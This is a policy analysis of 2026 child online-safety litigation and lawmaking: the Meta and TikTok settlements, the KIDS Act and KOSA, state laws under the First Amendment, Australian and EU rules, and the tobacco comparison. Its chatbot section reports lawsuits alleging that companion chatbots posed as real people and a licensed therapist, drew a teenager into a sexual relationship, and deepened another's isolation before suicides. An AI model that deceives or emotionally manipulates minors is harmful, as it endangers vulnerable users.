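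Keller's comparison, published on November 11, covers the Meta and TikTok agreements, and she has set up a table to track how any later ones differ. Texas, which made its own deal with Meta, had a trial against TikTok scheduled for the fall of 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. The deals YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already made with other plaintiffs would count toward Meta's condition only if they imposed equivalent limits on the companies.

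Calvert told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement gives Google and TikTok a clear way to avoid future suits by attorneys general, but that the companies might object to the product changes or to a price of about $5.3 billion, which includes Texas's share. TikTok has so far tried a cheaper approach, settling with one state at a time.

Other attorneys general have reason to hesitate before settling. Florida's attorney general, who is still suing Meta, said the states that settled with the company had done so for "peanuts." Most of those states also gave up their claims over Cambridge Analytica, for a combined $459 million. New Mexico, which stayed out, has since won a $25 billion judgment against Meta in a data privacy case, according to Keller. Meta could still get that judgment overturned or reduced on appeal, but it is more than 80 times the most that Alabama could receive from TikTok,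 and a state with strong evidence against TikTok can now weigh a settlement like Alabama's against an award of that size.

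## Laws passed for platforms and chatbots

Alabama's deal with TikTok limits one company in one state, while an act of Congress could set limits for every large platform nationwide. The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29, 2026, and a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on August 5, but by mid-November neither bill had passed both chambers. Several American states, Australia and the European Union had already passed laws without waiting for a jury to find against a platform.

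### The House bill and the Senate bill

KOSA predates most of the lawsuits, so they cannot have been the source of the idea. Members of Congress introduced the first version in the 2021–2022 session, before the states sued Meta. The Senate passed a similar version 91 to 3 in 2024, when no platform had yet faced a jury over addictive design (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). That bill stalled in the House. The verdicts of March 2026 did, however, give KOSA's supporters something to cite.

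The KIDS Act began as a Republican package of 12 smaller bills, which a House committee approved on a party-line vote in March 2026. In June the committee's senior Republican, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections and let states keep stricter laws. The House then passed the bill 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders had used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill needed 256 votes.

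The House package contains its own, weaker version of KOSA. Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares it with the Senate's:

| | House KIDS Act | Senate KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against the listed harms | Use "reasonable care" in creating any design feature, to prevent and reduce the listed harms |
| Harms listed | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; financial harm from deception | All of these, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety related to compulsive use |
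| Services covered | Platforms mainly for users' posts, with separate rules for games and chatbots | Also online games, messaging apps and video streaming |
| When a company "knows" a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It actually knew, or objective circumstances fairly imply that it did |
| Deadline for answering reports of harm | 10 days | 10 days, or 21 for platforms with fewer than 10 million monthly users |

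Both bills protect people under 17, whereas Meta's settlement with the states covers everyone under 18.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), as introduced, a video company could be liable if its own research found that autoplay kept many 14-year-olds watching past midnight and it left the feature unchanged. A reasonable person would have to agree that the company could foresee the harm and that autoplay contributed to it. The House bill's list of harms does not include compulsive use, and the list explicitly creates no duty of care.

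The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), requires a platform to give minors controls that limit any feature encouraging compulsive use, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and appearance filters. Each control must default to the most protective option "available on the covered platform," which leaves the company to decide which options exist. A platform that offered only a mild limit on autoplay could make that its default, and the government would have to prove that the control didn't really limit autoplay.

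The House bill may be stricter than Meta's settlement on personalized feeds. It requires an option to opt out of personalized recommendations and applies the same default rule to that option, so, read literally, it would make a minor's feed unpersonalized from the start. Pallone told the House that the bill makes platforms turn these systems off. Meta's settlement only requires the company to offer an unpersonalized feed. The settlement is stricter on hours of use. The House bill lets minors and their parents set a time limit, but the default rule does not cover that limit, so a teenager would have none unless the teenager or a parent set one.

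Age is a weak point in both bills. Neither requires a platform to verify ages, and the House bill also does not oblige a company to collect age information it would not otherwise gather. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to demand identification or facial scans anyway, because a company that "should have known" a user's age is safer if it has checked. Meta's settlement avoids this uncertainty by setting accuracy thresholds for age checks.

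The House bill would make more audit information public than the settlement does. Every platform would need an independent audit within 18 months of the law's passage and then once a year. It would have to publish some of the results, including how much time minors spend on the service and how often families use the safety controls. Under the settlement, the states apparently have to keep Meta's audit reports confidential.

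### Who would enforce them, and what would happen to state law

The FTC and state attorneys general would both enforce the KIDS Act. A company that broke it could owe civil penalties for a first violation, as under COPPA. Attorneys general could also seek damages for their residents. They would have to notify the FTC first, and they could not sue a company while a federal case over the same violations was pending. A federal agency could therefore delay state lawsuits by suing first, even if it then settled for a small sum.

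KOSA's sponsors have been more cautious about state enforcement. In 2024 they let only the FTC enforce the duty of care, after civil liberties groups warned that state attorneys general might use it against material they disliked. Concern about misuse remained. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, had supported the committee's work on chatbots, but in his office's *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) he warned that the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people," and pointed to the current FTC's treatment of transgender children.

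The KIDS Act would displace a state law only where the two conflict. It expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, as well as any state rule that gives minors greater protection. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that courts usually find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A state law that gave parents further controls would probably survive, but one that barred gaming platforms from limiting anyone's purchases would not.

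Supporters and opponents disagreed about what this meant for pending lawsuits. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House bill would let companies get cases like those in New Mexico and California thrown out, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Pallone told the House that he and Guthrie had written the clause so that those suits could continue. The text supports Pallone's reading, because the bill explicitly preserves state tort claims, which the 1969 cigarette label law did not. The bill also leaves Section 230 unchanged.

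Cantwell's concern is more persuasive apart from the preemption clause. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, expects platforms to defend themselves in court by citing the House bill, much as cigarette companies cited the warning label. A company could tell a jury that Congress had considered a duty of care and left it out.

### Why neither bill had become law

Unlike the McCain tobacco bill, KOSA had more than the 60 Senate supporters it needed, with 76 cosponsors in June 2026. It stalled partly because Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of its sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent before the autumn recess, and Rand Paul objected. A single objection defeats such a request. Senate leaders could still schedule debate and a vote, but that takes floor time.

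The larger obstacle is the House. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), members of each chamber treat the duty of care as non-negotiable, with one side insisting on it and the other refusing it. NetChoice, a trade group that represents large platforms, called the House version a real effort to improve on the Senate bill, though it thinks both violate the First Amendment. Fifteen children's and medical groups also backed the House bill, so some supporters of regulation are willing to accept the weaker text.

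Erin Houchin, a Republican representative from Indiana, complicates any compromise with a third position, a ban on social media accounts for everyone under 16. In September a House committee replaced the ban in one of her bills with a requirement that parents consent before a platform processes a younger user's data. She then introduced a new bill with the ban restored. The White House has been reluctant to regulate technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead Republican sponsor, has discussed with the White House a package that would combine KOSA with limits on state AI laws.

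By November, attention had shifted to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had put a different measure into a package of amendments to the bill. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Two senators also proposed banning contract terms that force such cases into private arbitration, a problem for families suing the gaming platform Roblox. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate panel that victims would have "a right in name only" without the ban.

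Both measures would allow more lawsuits, and neither would set rules for feeds or notifications. If Congress passes only these, the first federal response to the platform cases will therefore contain no such rules. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### State laws and the First Amendment

Several states acted before Congress. Technology companies, usually through NetChoice, challenged the state laws as limits on speech, and the results have depended heavily on which constitutional test the court applied.

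Courts apply *strict scrutiny* when a law treats speech differently because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive law would work, and it rarely succeeds. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* to laws that burden speech without regard to content. Such a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, a test similar to the one that the Massachusetts tobacco billboard rules failed in *Lorillard*. A law that restricts no speech needs only a conceivable *rational basis*. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied this test to laws that limit platforms' design features.

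An Ohio law required a parent's consent before anyone under 16 could open a social media account, but it exempted established news outlets and product-review sites. Federal judge Algenon Marbley reasoned that these exemptions favored some kinds of content over others, so he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and struck the law down in April 2025.

Florida's 2024 law bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15, but only on platforms with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. It applies whatever the posts are about. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025, but in November the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, voted two to one to let the state enforce it during the appeal. The majority thought the law was content-neutral and would probably pass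 intermediate scrutiny.

California's 2024 law on addictive feeds also focuses on features, but it had mixed results in court. It forbids platforms to give minors a personalized feed without a parent's consent, makes minors' accounts private by default, and hides like counts by default. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit blocked only the rule on like counts, which singled out one kind of information. The rule on private accounts passed intermediate scrutiny.

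The feed rule survived for a narrower reason, which is that NetChoice could not prove that the algorithms of all its members express their owners' views. Whether an algorithm does so depends on how it works. A feed that promotes posts its owner considers valuable looks more like an editor's choice than one that supplies whatever a user has lingered on. The court therefore refused to block the rule for everyone, though an individual company can still bring its own challenge. California still has a statute on the algorithm, a subject that the states' settlement with Meta left almost untouched.

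Provisional rulings like those on the Florida and California laws do not settle whether a law is constitutional. The clearest example is Mississippi's law, which requires platforms to verify ages and get parents' consent for minors' accounts. In August 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court let the state enforce the law while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but he agreed with the result because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the harm to its members justified blocking the law immediately.

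Courts have been more willing to accept age checks for pornography than for social media, where most of what a teenager might read is lawful for them to see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes adult websites verify ages. The KIDS Act contains a similar requirement. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that a separate Senate bill on the subject failed to leave committee in August because too few senators were present to complete the vote.

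These cases help explain the fight over the duty of care. David Inserra of the Cato Institute argues that KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. A platform worried about liability for eating disorders, for example, might remove posts by people recovering from them. KOSA's defenders can answer that the duty applies to design features, that minors may still search for whatever they like, and that the bill forbids enforcement based on users' viewpoints. The objection is strongest for harms that depend on a post's content and weakest for compulsive use, which autoplay can encourage whatever the video is about. The House's shorter list of harms avoids part of the problem but leaves out the injuries that families in the 2026 trials described.

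The KIDS Act would also allow only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., to hear constitutional challenges to it. This would prevent conflicting rulings from different regions, like those on graphic cigarette warnings.

### Australia and Europe

The law firm Cooley, which advises technology companies, argues in *Comprehensive online safety legislation comes to the US* (2026) that KOSA copies British, European and Australian laws. Those laws did not grow out of mass litigation.

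Australia's parliament passed its minimum-age law in November 2024, after a campaign by parents and newspapers. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. Meta earns that much from advertising in less than an hour and a half, so the maximum is small unless a regulator can impose it repeatedly.

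In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. This is good evidence that companies can find and remove accounts on a large scale within weeks, which they had often called impractical. It is much weaker evidence of the law's effect on children, because some will have opened new accounts with false ages or moved to apps the law does not cover. The count also does not measure whether children sleep better. Reddit challenged the law in Australia's High Court in December 2025. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, but Reddit relied on the freedom of political communication implied in the country's constitution.

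The European Union chose a general duty instead of an age limit. Its Digital Services Act makes platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. This is close to a duty of care, enforced by the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can demand documents and fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $14 billion if its advertising sales continued for a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. That is more than the states' settlement guarantees over ten years.

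The Commission's quickest success was against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case in April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. No American case has removed an engagement feature that fast. The inquiry into TikTok's main app, opened in February 2024, has been much slower. The Commission took two years to reach preliminary findings that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations made the app addictive. A company can respond to such findings before the Commission decides, and can then appeal to the EU's courts.

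In 2023 the French parliament passed a law requiring platforms to refuse accounts to children under 15 without a parent's consent, but it failed for reasons unrelated to speech. The European Commission objected that the law conflicted with EU rules, under which one country generally cannot impose its own duties on platforms based in another. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. The French government did not bring the law into force. Preemption therefore limits national legislatures in Europe much as it limits American states, although in this case the EU already had a substantial law of its own.

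### Chatbots

The first statute on AI chatbots came within a year of the first prominent lawsuit over them. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots that play invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and had presented themselves as real people and as a licensed therapist.

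The suit's main legal contribution was a May 2025 ruling in which Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but she was not prepared to treat it as speech at such an early stage. Section 230 is also a weak defense, since the company's own software writes the replies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

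In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had deepened his isolation and failed to direct him to help. Their case extended the argument made against companion apps to a general-purpose assistant. In September OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Garcia and Raine's father testified to a Senate panel.

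California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots on October 13, 2025, before either case had produced a verdict or a settlement. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell people that they are talking with software if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

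The law passed quickly, but was somewhat weaker as a result. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots foreseeably capable of harming them. He thought it might amount to a ban.

Part of the KIDS Act would similarly require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking with AI, give them a crisis hotline if they mention suicide, and advise a break after three hours of uninterrupted use. It would also forbid chatbots from falsely telling minors that they are licensed professionals, which was one of Garcia's allegations. Unlike California's law, it would give enforcement power only to the FTC and the states. Families could not sue under it, but they could still bring claims under state tort law.

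The Senate committee that approved KOSA went further on chatbots. Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists two chatbot bills that senators passed by voice vote that day:

- **The CHATBOT Act** would require a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. Parents could limit the hours and switch off notifications and rewards. If a child with a linked family account expressed suicidal thoughts, the company would have to notify the parent.
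- **The Youth AI Privacy Act** would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict how long companies keep and use memories of children's conversations.

Senators disagreed about chatbot memory. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, wanted to let parents allow longer storage, because a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions is more useful for learning a language. Cantwell thought unlimited memory endangered children. Companies are still developing such features, whereas Congress regulated cigarettes long after their design had settled.

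Families' testimony did more to advance these bills than internal documents did. The first chatbot suits produced detailed complaints but no archive like the one from the Minnesota tobacco case, and parents were willing to speak in public. The complaints and testimony were enough to secure disclosures and crisis referrals, which few people oppose. There is much less evidence about how often chatbots harm young people. The KIDS Act requires a four-year study of their effects on minors' mental health, so Congress would receive the results several years after the rules took effect.

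## Arguments over the tobacco comparison

In 2026 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would rather have her children smoke than leave them alone on social media. She later said she had not meant to play down smoking. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), a post by the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, warned that ranking the two harms oversimplifies both. But the group saw a similarity in how technology and tobacco companies lobby to delay regulation.

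Plaintiffs' lawyers often compare the conduct of platforms and tobacco companies, while critics compare their products. The plaintiffs' main complaint in the Los Angeles cases accuses the platforms of treating a child user as a future adult user, as cigarette makers did with young smokers. The BMJ went further after the March 2026 verdicts and called the likeness structural. Tews (2026) argues in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, an American Enterprise Institute article, that the analogy fails because social media carries speech, has real benefits and puts no dangerous substance into the body.

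### How large the harm is

A smoker's risk of lung cancer rises with the number of cigarettes smoked each day and the years of smoking. ASH says smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users, and the FDA says no tobacco product is safe. For social media, a 2022 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found that the odds of depression rose by about 13 percent for each extra hour of daily use. But the studies it pooled measured symptoms, not deaths, and light use may do no harm. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*, young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher wellbeing than those who don't use it at all. This does not prove that light use is good for them, since teenagers without accounts may differ in other ways, such as having fewer friends. Most adolescents may also use it for longer than that, since one estimate puts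 their average at 2.5 hours a day.

One of the two main ways researchers study the link between digital media use and depression is to follow young people over time and see whether heavier users develop more symptoms. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled 153 such studies of social media, video games and other digital media. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 students in Melbourne, and *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 in London.

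Other researchers randomly assign people to cut back on social media or carry on as usual. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants.

| Study | Comparison | Result for depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Teague and colleagues | More social media use against less | Correlation of 0.09 |
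| *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* | More than two hours a day against less than one | 6.3 more teenagers in every 100 with high symptoms a year later |
| *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* | More than three hours a day at age 11 to 12 against 30 minutes or less | Odds of more severe symptoms at 13 to 15 were 1.47 times as high |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | Cutting back for at least a day against no limit | 0.22 standard deviations lower |
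| May and colleagues | Cutting back or stopping against no change | 0.25 standard deviations lower |

If teenagers are divided into heavier and lighter users, and into a more and a less depressed half, a correlation of 0.09 means that about 54.5 percent of the heavier users fall in the more depressed half, compared with 45.5 percent of the lighter users. Teague and colleagues describe effects of this size as similar to those of physical inactivity or a poor diet, and argue that small effects add up across a population. But only about a fifth of the results they pooled adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, so some of the link may come from unhappy teenagers turning to their phones. The link with depression was also weaker in studies that followed children for more than a year, whereas the damage from smoking builds up over decades.

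Some researchers doubt that the link between social media use and poor mental health is causal. Cheng and Humphrey (2026), describing their study of teenagers for the news site PsyPost, reported little evidence that time on social media or video games caused mental health problems. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health* reviewed 69 longitudinal studies of social media and found that long or frequent use was not consistently tied to harm, whereas "problematic" use was. *Social media use and adolescent mental health*, which examined 72 earlier reviews, describes the findings as "inconsistent and contradictory."

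The experiments are better evidence of cause, because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start. An effect of 0.22 standard deviations means that about 59 of every 100 people who cut back would have fewer symptoms than the average person who did not, compared with 50 if cutting back had no effect. However, most experiments lasted one to three weeks and recruited people of college age. Participants also knew whether they had cut back, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

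Two British projects come closer to testing the limits in Meta's settlement. Researchers in Bradford planned to launch a trial in autumn 2026 with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. Half would use an app that caps their time on social media for six weeks, according to Yorkshire and Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*. The government also commissioned a pilot of restrictions for 13- to 17-year-olds, which Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that the pilot covered 309 households for a month. Teenagers said they slept and concentrated better with a 15-minute daily limit per app, a night curfew or no access to certain apps. The pilot relied on families' own accounts, so it cannot show how large the benefit was.

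### How plaintiffs answer

Plaintiffs argue that particular features harm particular children. A study of average use can hide such harm because it groups a teenager who messages friends after school with one who scrolls until 3 a.m. Plaintiffs also rely on the companies' own research. Documents from the school districts' lawsuit describe a 2020 experiment called Project Mercury, in which Meta asked randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and said that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee reportedly compared withholding the results to the tobacco industry's silence about its own research.

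Project Mercury has the same weakness as other short experiments, since its participants knew they had left Facebook. It is more useful for proving deception, because it indicates what the company knew.

Tews also objects to the word "addiction." The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, lists gambling disorder as the only behavioral addiction and omits social media. The objection is a fair warning against treating every heavy user as an addict, but official categories can lag behind the evidence. Surgeon General's reports classed smoking as a habit in 1964 and did not conclude that nicotine is addictive until 1988. Gambling also shows that an addiction does not require a drug. Neither point proves that psychiatrists will eventually add social media to the list.

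A stronger objection to the comparison is that social media has benefits. Tews cites a 2024 National Academies report that describes how platforms connect friends and family and help people follow the news. A court that treated Instagram like a cigarette would ignore these benefits. Claims about a platform's design avoid this problem if a safer version could keep the benefits. For example, teenagers can stay in touch with friends without autoplay videos or midnight notifications.

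### Who pays when the product is free

Cigarette makers passed the cost of the 1998 settlement on to smokers, and the higher price accounted for most of the settlement's measured effect on smoking. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that most platforms are free, so they cannot recover their losses by charging users more. The article adds that the tobacco companies hardly changed their product or business model, whereas a platform that cannot raise prices may have to change its product.

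Meta's guaranteed installments alone give it no reason to reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps. The Master Settlement Agreement charges tobacco companies for each cigarette they ship, but Meta owes the same installments however long teenagers stay. Suppose 20 million American teenagers each spent an hour a day on the apps, or 7.3 billion hours a year in total. Meta's yearly installment of about $1.16 billion would come to 16 cents an hour. If Meta actually owed 16 cents for each of those hours, it would have a reason to shorten sessions that earned less than that rate from advertising.

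A charge per hour would also have a drawback, because states would collect more money when teenagers scrolled more. The fixed sum avoids that conflict of interest and spares users the cost. Smokers, many of them on low incomes, paid most of the tobacco settlement, while Meta's shareholders will probably pay most of Meta's.

Galloway (2026), in *Little Tobacco Moment*, calls the settlement a victory for Meta because the company's shares rose 1 percent on the news. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, that is a gain of $14 billion, more than the guaranteed installments cost in today's money. Shares often move that much in a day for other reasons, so the rise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with investors having feared something worse. Tobacco shares also did well after 1998.

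Meta's settlement relies on a daily time limit to reduce use, as higher prices reduced smoking. Higher prices discouraged some people from ever starting to smoke, but a two-hour limit does not affect a teenager who uses Instagram for one hour a day. The limit cuts the heaviest use, where the evidence of harm is stronger.

### Speech and design

Tews first objects that a cigarette expresses nothing, so suing its maker raises no First Amendment problem, while a suit over a feed affects what users can say and read. This contrast holds for the products but less so for the remedies, because the Master Settlement Agreement restricted advertising, which is speech. The states needed the companies' consent partly for that reason.

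Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design, and Syracuse Law Review's *Legal Challenges Continue Against Social Media Companies* counts the platforms' algorithms as part of that design. The argument is easiest to accept when the harm does not depend on what a post contains, as when a notification wakes a child at 2 a.m. It is harder to accept when a teenager feels worse about her body after seeing certain pictures, because the algorithm's effect then depends on what other people posted.

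A time limit can still restrict speech, because a teenager who reaches a two-hour limit loses access to news and political discussion along with everything else.

*Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point' for reining in Big Tech* (Bond, 2026) reports that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, worries about children's right to speak and find information online. Jain also doubts that age checks are wise if they could lead companies to collect more data. An online platform may keep a record of a user's identification, while a shop assistant can look at a young smoker's and hand it back.

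### Policy made in a settlement

Critics of what they call *regulation through litigation* argue that lawsuits let officials make policy without a legislature's approval. The economist Kip Viscusi has long argued that the MSA's payments work like an excise tax on cigarettes. Attorneys general and tobacco companies set the rate in private negotiations, and smokers paid it although no legislature had voted for it.

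Robert Reich, President Clinton's former labor secretary, objected to making law through settlement talks in The Wall Street Journal in January 2000, when the federal government was suing cigarette makers and considering action against gun makers. He accepted that both industries had used money to influence Congress, but he thought that such settlements weakened democracy further and that people who wanted change should fix the politics instead.

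The tax objection applies less to Meta, because teenagers do not pay its installments. The objection to making rules in private applies more strongly, because the settlement sets hours for millions of people who were not parties to it. Jain told Bond that Congress and agencies normally make such rules, with safeguards for constitutional rights. The FDA considered more than 700,000 public comments before issuing its 1996 tobacco rule, whereas Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the Meta judgment on the day the parties asked for it.

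Lawyers' fees add to critics' suspicion. David Ozgo, writing in RealClearMarkets in April 2026, estimates that private law firms collected $12 billion to $15 billion from the MSA and argues that its success gave lawyers a business model to apply to new industries. He places the social media suits in a long line of alarms about new media, including Parliament's ban on public plays in 1642. The earlier alarms are a reason to ask for good evidence, but they don't show whether Instagram harms children. Ozgo also notes that by 1998 nobody could plausibly claim ignorance of the dangers of smoking. States sued cigarette makers decades after scientists had established that smoking was harmful, but they sued platforms while researchers were still arguing about the harm from social media.

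Defenders answer that courts act because legislatures have not. Carol Villegas, a lawyer who has litigated against Meta, told Gaskin (2026), in *Meta's Big Tobacco Moment Isn't About the Money*, that litigation is "almost tantamount to regulation" when Congress will not regulate. Clare Morell, of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research group, argues that parents and states are filling a gap left by Congress. Kent, Vidal and Aaron (2026), in *The Public Health Potential of Social Media Litigation*, consider how courts can encourage safer designs and more transparency. Isabel Sunderland of Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, told Bond that documents from the 2026 trials could also help lawmakers write laws and defend them in court.

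If an industry has captured Congress, waiting for Congress to act protects that industry, but a stalled bill does not prove capture. Platforms and their trade group have fought many proposals, but civil liberties groups have also opposed the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), and the House and Senate disagree about what a good law would say. Several state legislatures have passed laws of their own. Most state attorneys general are elected, so voters can remove them, though a voter in Ohio has no say over a settlement clause that California negotiated.

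### Self-regulation and smaller companies

Tobacco campaigners are especially wary of letting companies police themselves. ASH argues that a company profiting from a harmful product has too great a conflict of interest to solve the problem. Meta's behavior somewhat supports this view. Villegas told Gaskin that the company began its advertising campaign about protecting teenagers after the lawsuits began.

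Dona Fraser of BBB National Programs, which runs a children's privacy program approved by the FTC, distinguishes industry self-regulation from independent self-regulation by an outside body. Her organization has a stake in that distinction, but it is useful for judging Meta's settlement. An outside auditor checks whether Meta has kept its promises, but Meta helps choose the auditor and can ignore some of its advice.

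Gaskin presents the foundation that the MSA created, now Truth Initiative, as an independent watchdog that Meta's settlement might yet match. But Truth Initiative ran advertising campaigns and research, and had no power to inspect cigarette companies. Meta has offered to support a research foundation, and the history of tobacco gives reason for caution about that too, because cigarette makers funded the Council for Tobacco Research for decades and the states insisted on closing it.

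Strict rules can also protect the companies they restrict from smaller competitors. Age checks and audits cost a small platform almost as much to set up as a large one. If they cost $5 million a year, a service with 5 million users would pay $1 per user, while a service with 500 million would pay one cent. Villegas told Gaskin that smaller companies may fear that even a fraction of Meta's payment would bankrupt them. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small services, as the clause on rivals in Meta's settlement does, but too generous an exemption would let teenagers move to apps with no limits.

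### Doubts about tobacco as a model

Some people who want stricter regulation think tobacco is the wrong model. Juvaria Shahid, a critic of Meta, calls the analogy inapt because cigarettes do not collect information about their users. The states alleged that Meta built profiles of its users' behavior and interests and let advertisers target people with them. A settlement modeled on tobacco could limit hours and notifications while leaving this profiling and ad targeting largely alone.

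Others question whether the tobacco settlement deserves so much credit. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the most important effect of the tobacco suits was to change how people saw the industry. That is plausible but hard to measure, because cigarette sales had been falling since 1981. Secondhand smoke also gave nonsmokers a reason to support restrictions. Social media affects nonusers differently. A teenager who stays off Instagram may lose touch with friends who use it, which is an argument for limits that apply to everyone at once.

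ASH credits the fall in smoking to government action, including Britain's smoke-free laws, graphic warnings and standardized packaging, which Britain adopted without an equivalent of the MSA. ASH partly agrees with Ozgo on the choice between lawsuits and legislation. Ozgo opposes the suits against Meta and would rather have Congress address young people's use of social media, as it did with television in the 1960s and 1990s. They disagree about how much the law should restrict. ASH wants rules strong enough to force an industry to change, while Ozgo wants parents and users to take more responsibility.
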